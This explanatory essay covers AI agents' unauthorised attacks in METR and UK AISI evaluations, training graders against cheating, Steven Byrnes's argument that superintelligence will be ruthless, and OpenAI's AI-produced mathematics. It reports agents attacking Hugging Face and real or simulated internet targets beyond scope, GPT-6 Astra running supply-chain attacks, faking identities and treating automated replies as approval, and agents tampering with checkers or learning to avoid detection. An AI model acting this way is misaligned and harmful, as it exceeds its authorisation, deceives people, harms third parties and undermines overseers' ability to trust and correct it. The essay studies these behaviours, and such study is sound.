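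Little of this behaviour came from agents misjudging what was allowed. In the transcripts METR checked on this point, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and METR saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. An earlier account in Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. The agent that waited for "GO" treated another agent's message as authorisation, but only after recognising the limit itself.

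METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and warns that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was analysing. METR also did not have time to inspect the tags in detail. The exact counts are therefore less reliable than the quotations.

The attack was an attempt at an extreme strategy. It overrode a company's control of its own servers, and people taking a test would almost never do it, but it didn't score high. The agents only thought it might help, and often had no clear idea how. They were persistent and inventive but wrong about their objective. Agents that were better at searching over outcomes would have submitted the flag and stopped.

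### Unauthorised attacks in British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found similar behaviour in its own tests. In one exercise, AISI compared seven models on two simulated networks over 122 runs. It identified 19 cases in which a model acted against targets on the real internet without authorisation. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, and the rest involved Anthropic's Mythos.

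Misjudgement is a more serious possibility. AISI told the agents which networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it also gave them live internet access to download tools. An agent that has spent hours attacking imaginary companies might mistake a real one for part of the exercise. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, AISI said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and that its analysis so far was mixed.

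A later test avoided any harm to real systems by simulating everything, including the internet. In September 2026, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model started with a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. It could then go beyond the scope of the exercise and carry out a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed such an attack:

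| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

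When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. A clear rule should have ended the attacks if misjudgement were their only cause. Astra also often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra justified attacks as not dangerous or not forbidden.

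This looks more like an employee seeking cover for a decision he has already made than like an honest mistake. Human criminals often carry out supply-chain attacks, but a security tester with a written list of permitted targets would almost never do so. Astra may therefore have used means typical of people in a different role. Imitation could explain that, and so could pursuit of the goal by a model that knows a lot about attacks. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

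OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, based on tests that included a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* says OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that undercut this claim.

Both results could be correct, because a model may respect limits more often in everyday programming and less often after repeated failure on a hacking task. The share of completed attacks depends on skill as well as willingness, and Astra is a much more capable hacker than Sol. But skill can't explain the whole difference, because AISI also found more unauthorised activity overall.

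OpenAI then shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra had appeared by December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that it and GPT-6 Astra took over the target systems of a well-defended simulated company in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had assigned the attack, so the result is evidence of ability, not misconduct. The models also benefited from a mistake in the network's configuration. A hired attacker should use openings that the designers overlooked, and developers want models to be resourceful in this way. But it is hard to get a model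 to look for every opening inside the permitted area and ignore those outside it.

### How common this is in ordinary use

There is no good public figure for how often this behaviour occurs. METR mentions that OpenAI found relevant incidents while monitoring its internal deployments, so the behaviour isn't confined to tests, but METR gives no rate.

The rates from tests are a poor substitute. AISI's 29.2% comes from a situation in which the model had already failed and its usual safeguards were off. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them. But among the agents that had found the message board before the attack began, nearly all took part. A single percentage would hide how much the behaviour depends on what an agent encounters.

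After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the system prompt and scaffold of the ordinary ChatGPT product. This is evidence against a fixed drive to maximise the score, because the task is the same in both settings. A model whose habits depend on context could act carefully as ChatGPT but focus on the score in the other setting. But the comparison doesn't show whether the prompt changed what the model was inclined to do or the scaffold changed what it could do.

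Most people also give agents tasks that are possible, and stop the agents long before they have worked for several days. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning accounted for most of the incident, and that some tried riskier strategies as they worked longer. Ordinary use will become more like the tests as companies give agents longer and harder jobs.

### Paying an agent to stop

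OpenAI's response includes more training in which graders assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The invented example suggests why rewarding an agent for stopping matters so much. Where honest debugging passes 60% of the time, graders only have to catch about 38% of checker changes to make honesty the better-paid habit. Where it passes 1% of the time, they have to catch about 99%. But if an agent could earn 30% of the full reward by reporting that the task seemed broken, catching about 69% would be enough. (Too generous a reward would teach it to give up on difficult tasks that it could have solved.)

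If graders catch only clumsy cheating, training strengthens whatever cheating they miss. METR therefore regards Sol's fairly open misbehaviour as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model showed much less open misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

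## Can an AI go far beyond human knowledge and still rely on human-like heuristics?

Graders can judge the way an agent did a job if they know how a decent person would have done it. They have less basis for judging when the job is to discover something nobody knows. Steven Byrnes thinks an AI that could make such discoveries on a large scale would not stay human-like unless someone first invented a way to keep it that way.

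In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Byrnes starts from the fact that impressive achievements need an explanation. An AI that invents a new branch of science has found actions that chance would almost never produce. Byrnes believes that, in practice, an AI can find such actions only by imitating people who already have the skill or by choosing actions for their results. He calls the latter consequentialism, which includes both search over outcomes and reinforcement learning.

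An AI that imitates people picks up their scruples as well as their skills, but Byrnes expects methods based on consequences to be ruthless by default, because they favor whatever raises the score. With enough optimization of this kind, the rule "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

Byrnes thinks that if language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far past what people have written, and developers will eventually build another kind of AI that can. If someone does take language models far past human knowledge, he thinks it will be by making them rely on consequences. He considers the first outcome more likely but expects ruthless AI in both cases. He accepts that today's models owe their competence to human data, but denies that a superintelligence could keep the human-like character that comes with it.

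### A thousand years in a sealed box

Since 30,000 BC, people have invented science, technology and the modern economy without anyone giving them training data. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world to explore, and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. He predicts that they would not have made comparable progress.

One reason is that Byrnes doubts a model can learn a whole new field from text in its prompt. Suppose developers removed all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several textbooks on the subject in its prompt. In the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The ideas depend on one another (eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't know what a matrix is), and a network with fixed weights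 has to work them all out again in a single forward pass for every token it writes. A student could learn the subject in weeks or months because her brain changes as she reads. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run this experiment.

If he is right, the models in the box would have to keep changing their weights. No human text about the new fields would exist, so they would have to train on their own ideas and somehow decide which ones to keep. Byrnes expects errors to build up if they keep whatever seems right. For example, if 1% of accepted ideas are wrong and each new idea depends on 100 accepted ones, about 63% of new ideas will depend on at least one mistake.

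On the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes told its host, Liron, that the models would therefore have to keep the ideas that lead to good results. Over the centuries, this selection would replace more and more of what they had learned from people. If each year of training preserved 95% of pretraining's influence, only 0.6% would be left after a century. (The 95% is invented, and real influence may not fade so evenly.)

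This is a good argument that the models would need some check on their ideas, but a weaker one that the check would make them ruthless.

### People invent things without being ruthless

Human brains learn from consequences and plan for results, yet most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain. He is researching how these instincts work so that developers might give an AI something similar. He warns that the human example doesn't prove this is feasible, since an AI might also need a human body and a childhood among other people.

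One commenter on Byrnes's February post thinks ordinary selection might be enough to produce real care. People who only pretended to care about their friends would find it hard to keep pretending, so evolution favoured people who really did care. Developers could apply similar pressure to an AI, and they can watch it much more closely than friends can watch each other.

Byrnes replies that a clever enough ruthless agent can copy any honest behaviour that is useful to it. Selection then doesn't favour the honest agent, and may favour the ruthless one if it sometimes cheats without getting caught. He acknowledges that human love and loyalty are a problem for this argument, because evolution produced them. He argues that evolution had no way to give people a direct desire for many grandchildren, and that people don't plan well enough for such a desire to have helped much.

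On this explanation, an agent's ruthlessness depends on how well it plans compared with how well its overseers can check it. If an agent repairs software and sometimes gets caught being dishonest, honesty may be the easier habit to learn, especially if it starts out with motives from human text. The argument for expecting ruthlessness gets stronger as the agent gets better at predicting what its overseers will notice.

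### Could a model learn how people learn?

Another reply is that a good enough imitator would imitate how people invent things. People invented writing, so a perfect imitation of early humans would eventually invent it too, and it would presumably keep their scruples.

Byrnes thinks language models imitate people at a particular moment much better than they imitate how people change. In his example, a model can write like Joe today, or like Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. If a thousand people kept diaries while learning the subject, a model trained on the diaries would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes. But Byrnes doubts it would learn how to make sense of a subject nobody had written about. He compares this to trying to learn by imitation how AlphaZero improves through playing against itself.

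A commenter on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* objects that a model can write notes. It can put what its last layer works out into the text, and its first layer can read that at the next step. With practice, the model might learn to write explanations that suit it unusually well. Byrnes answers that the notes only lengthen the text the model has to read, and it still has to understand that text in one pass.

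Xu and colleagues' experiment with branching paths gives some support to both, since a model could plan much further by writing out the steps than it could in one pass. But the task used simple connections that the model could already interpret, so it doesn't show that a model can learn a large set of unfamiliar concepts from notes.

Developers can also change the weights without rewarding results. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes a task and an expert's demonstration, while the student's includes only the task. Training then moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's on text the student has written. The model can learn a new skill this way without anyone scoring outcomes, so Byrnes's claim can't apply to every kind of continued learning. However, the method needs an expert's demonstration,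 and no one in the sealed box would be an expert in a field that did not yet exist.

### What chess and Go separate

Board games separate two issues that the dilemma runs together: where a system's heuristics came from, and whether it searches when it acts.

Imitation alone can take a system somewhat beyond the people it learned from. Suppose many weak chess players face a position with seven reasonable moves. Each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other six at random, so each of those is played 10% of the time. A model that imitates the group perfectly and samples from its predictions will also find the best move 40% of the time. If it always plays the move it predicts is most likely, it will find the best one every time.

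The model outplays every person in its data without looking ahead, because their mistakes cancel out. But if 60% of them make the same tempting but mistaken capture, the model will always make it too. Imitation can combine what people know and filter out the errors they don't share, but that is no reason to expect a discovery that none of them was close to making.

Go shows how much an AI can gain by learning without human data. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. At each turn, a search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the network learned to predict the search's choices. The improved network then guided the next search. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had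 beaten Lee by 100 games to 0.

This training gave the network very strong heuristics that came from search. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's judgements also got its heuristics from search, and it reached grandmaster level without searching ahead. A system can therefore go far beyond human knowledge and still run mostly on heuristics, but learning from search does not make those heuristics human-like. A language model that learned from records of other models' successful searches would be in a similar position, even if its developers never rewarded it for a result.

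AlphaGo Zero is also the best-known example used to argue for learning from experience, since human data can't teach a system what people haven't discovered. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued for this approach in their 2025 essay "The Era of Experience". Byrnes replied that their approach has an unsolved technical alignment problem.

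Go is an unusually easy case, because the rules determine exactly who won, a program can readily play millions of games, and a ruthless move hurts nobody. An agent trained by running a real company would learn from whatever its developers could measure, such as sales or customer ratings, which leave out much of what people care about.

### Selecting true ideas or profitable actions

The models in the sealed box need feedback on which ideas are right, which seems different from rewards for achieving goals. One of Byrnes's commenters points out that people constantly learn from random surprises. This kind of learning is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal, and it doesn't seem very dangerous.

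Byrnes replies that an AI can use surprises to correct its beliefs but can't learn from them what to do in a new situation, and that thinking also involves choosing what to do. In his example, a mathematician tries a proof strategy that fails and becomes less likely to use it on similar problems, so even pure thought involves learning from results.

But learning this way makes Bob a better mathematician without making him ruthless. What he learns depends on which ways of succeeding were open to him. If a program he can't tamper with checks his proofs, only valid proofs will pass, so success reinforces the habits that produce them. If he can edit the checker, as the overnight software agent can edit its test suite, success can also reinforce tampering. Selecting ideas for truth is therefore fairly safe when only true ideas can pass. Byrnes himself is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or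 design chips.

The inhabitants of the sealed box would have many more options. They would have to decide which problems to work on, who gets the computers and whose claims to trust, and they couldn't settle those questions with a proof checker. Outside mathematics, finding the truth often requires acting on the world. A company learns whether a drug works by giving it to patients, and an AI rewarded only for learning quickly might treat those patients badly.

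One commenter thinks models would more likely than not stay decent if developers kept training them for good character as they learn. Byrnes objects that such training works because, in human text, people who describe themselves as honest usually go on to behave honestly. The further a model's weights drift from what it learned from that text, the less reason we have to expect that connection to hold. He also expects a model under strong training to find ways to fool a judge that never changes. This worry is serious for an AI that spends a thousand years inventing things unsupervised, but much less so for one that works for a few months on problems people understand.

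### OpenAI's mathematical results

In September 2026, an AI system solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an unreleased model proved it can. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can develop a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

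About 10,000 agents, each a copy of the model, worked on the problem at once. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. People at OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the question. When about 100 agents solved a related problem for fluids without friction, the company moved agents from other problems and put that solution in their prompts. It also used its Codex tool to collect the groups' most useful ideas and pass them on. The proof took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent.

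The main idea came from humans. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed. They had combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the force it needed wasn't smooth, so the remaining step was to make the force smooth.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The code ran as it should. Mathematicians believed the result but found the 166-page paper nearly unreadable, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Lean can't check whether the paper makes the same argument as the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports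 that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two arguments differ. Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution.

In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results. They came from about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about 9% of them.

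These results are less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

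Later that month, OpenAI said the model had also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about how slow any algorithm for certain logic puzzles must be. Experts had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. Inc. Russia reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate it, are checking the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT, and that OpenAI has published a Lean version.

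### Whether the results break the dilemma

The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a system of AI agents can prove something no person had proved. It counts against Byrnes's first alternative only if the model got its ability mainly from imitation, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe the model's training. If the ability came from training on outcomes, the proof fits his second alternative. Even then, it wouldn't be evidence of ruthlessness, because the agents were asked for a proof and produced one.

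Byrnes also sets a higher bar for going far beyond human knowledge. His sealed box has no internet, no Córdoba and no staff to pass good ideas between groups, and its inhabitants have to invent whole new fields and build on them. The agents took a difficult further step in an established field. Disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be a bigger departure if the proof holds up, because experts believed the hypothesis was true. Infobae reports that some mathematicians also suspect the model itself came up with some of the questions in the October papers, which would make its work more like open-ended research. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

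The results do weaken Byrnes's claim about context. The agents built on one another's new results for more than three days, largely through messages and prompts. But the mathematics used many concepts that would have been in the model's training data. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model during the project, so some of the progress may have come from the new weights.

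One result that Byrnes says might confuse him is a model succeeding at something its base model had only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of doing, however cleverly researchers sampled from it. Later training would have supplied at least 332 bits, compared with about 8 in his earlier example of a proof. Running ten thousand agents that share their best ideas is a very clever way of sampling, so we can't tell from the Navier–Stokes proof alone how much the training added. OpenAI could find out more by giving the same tools, prompts and number of agents to a version of the model with little training on outcomes. If that version also found the proof, its success would be due mostly to what it had learned from human text and to the agents' joint search.
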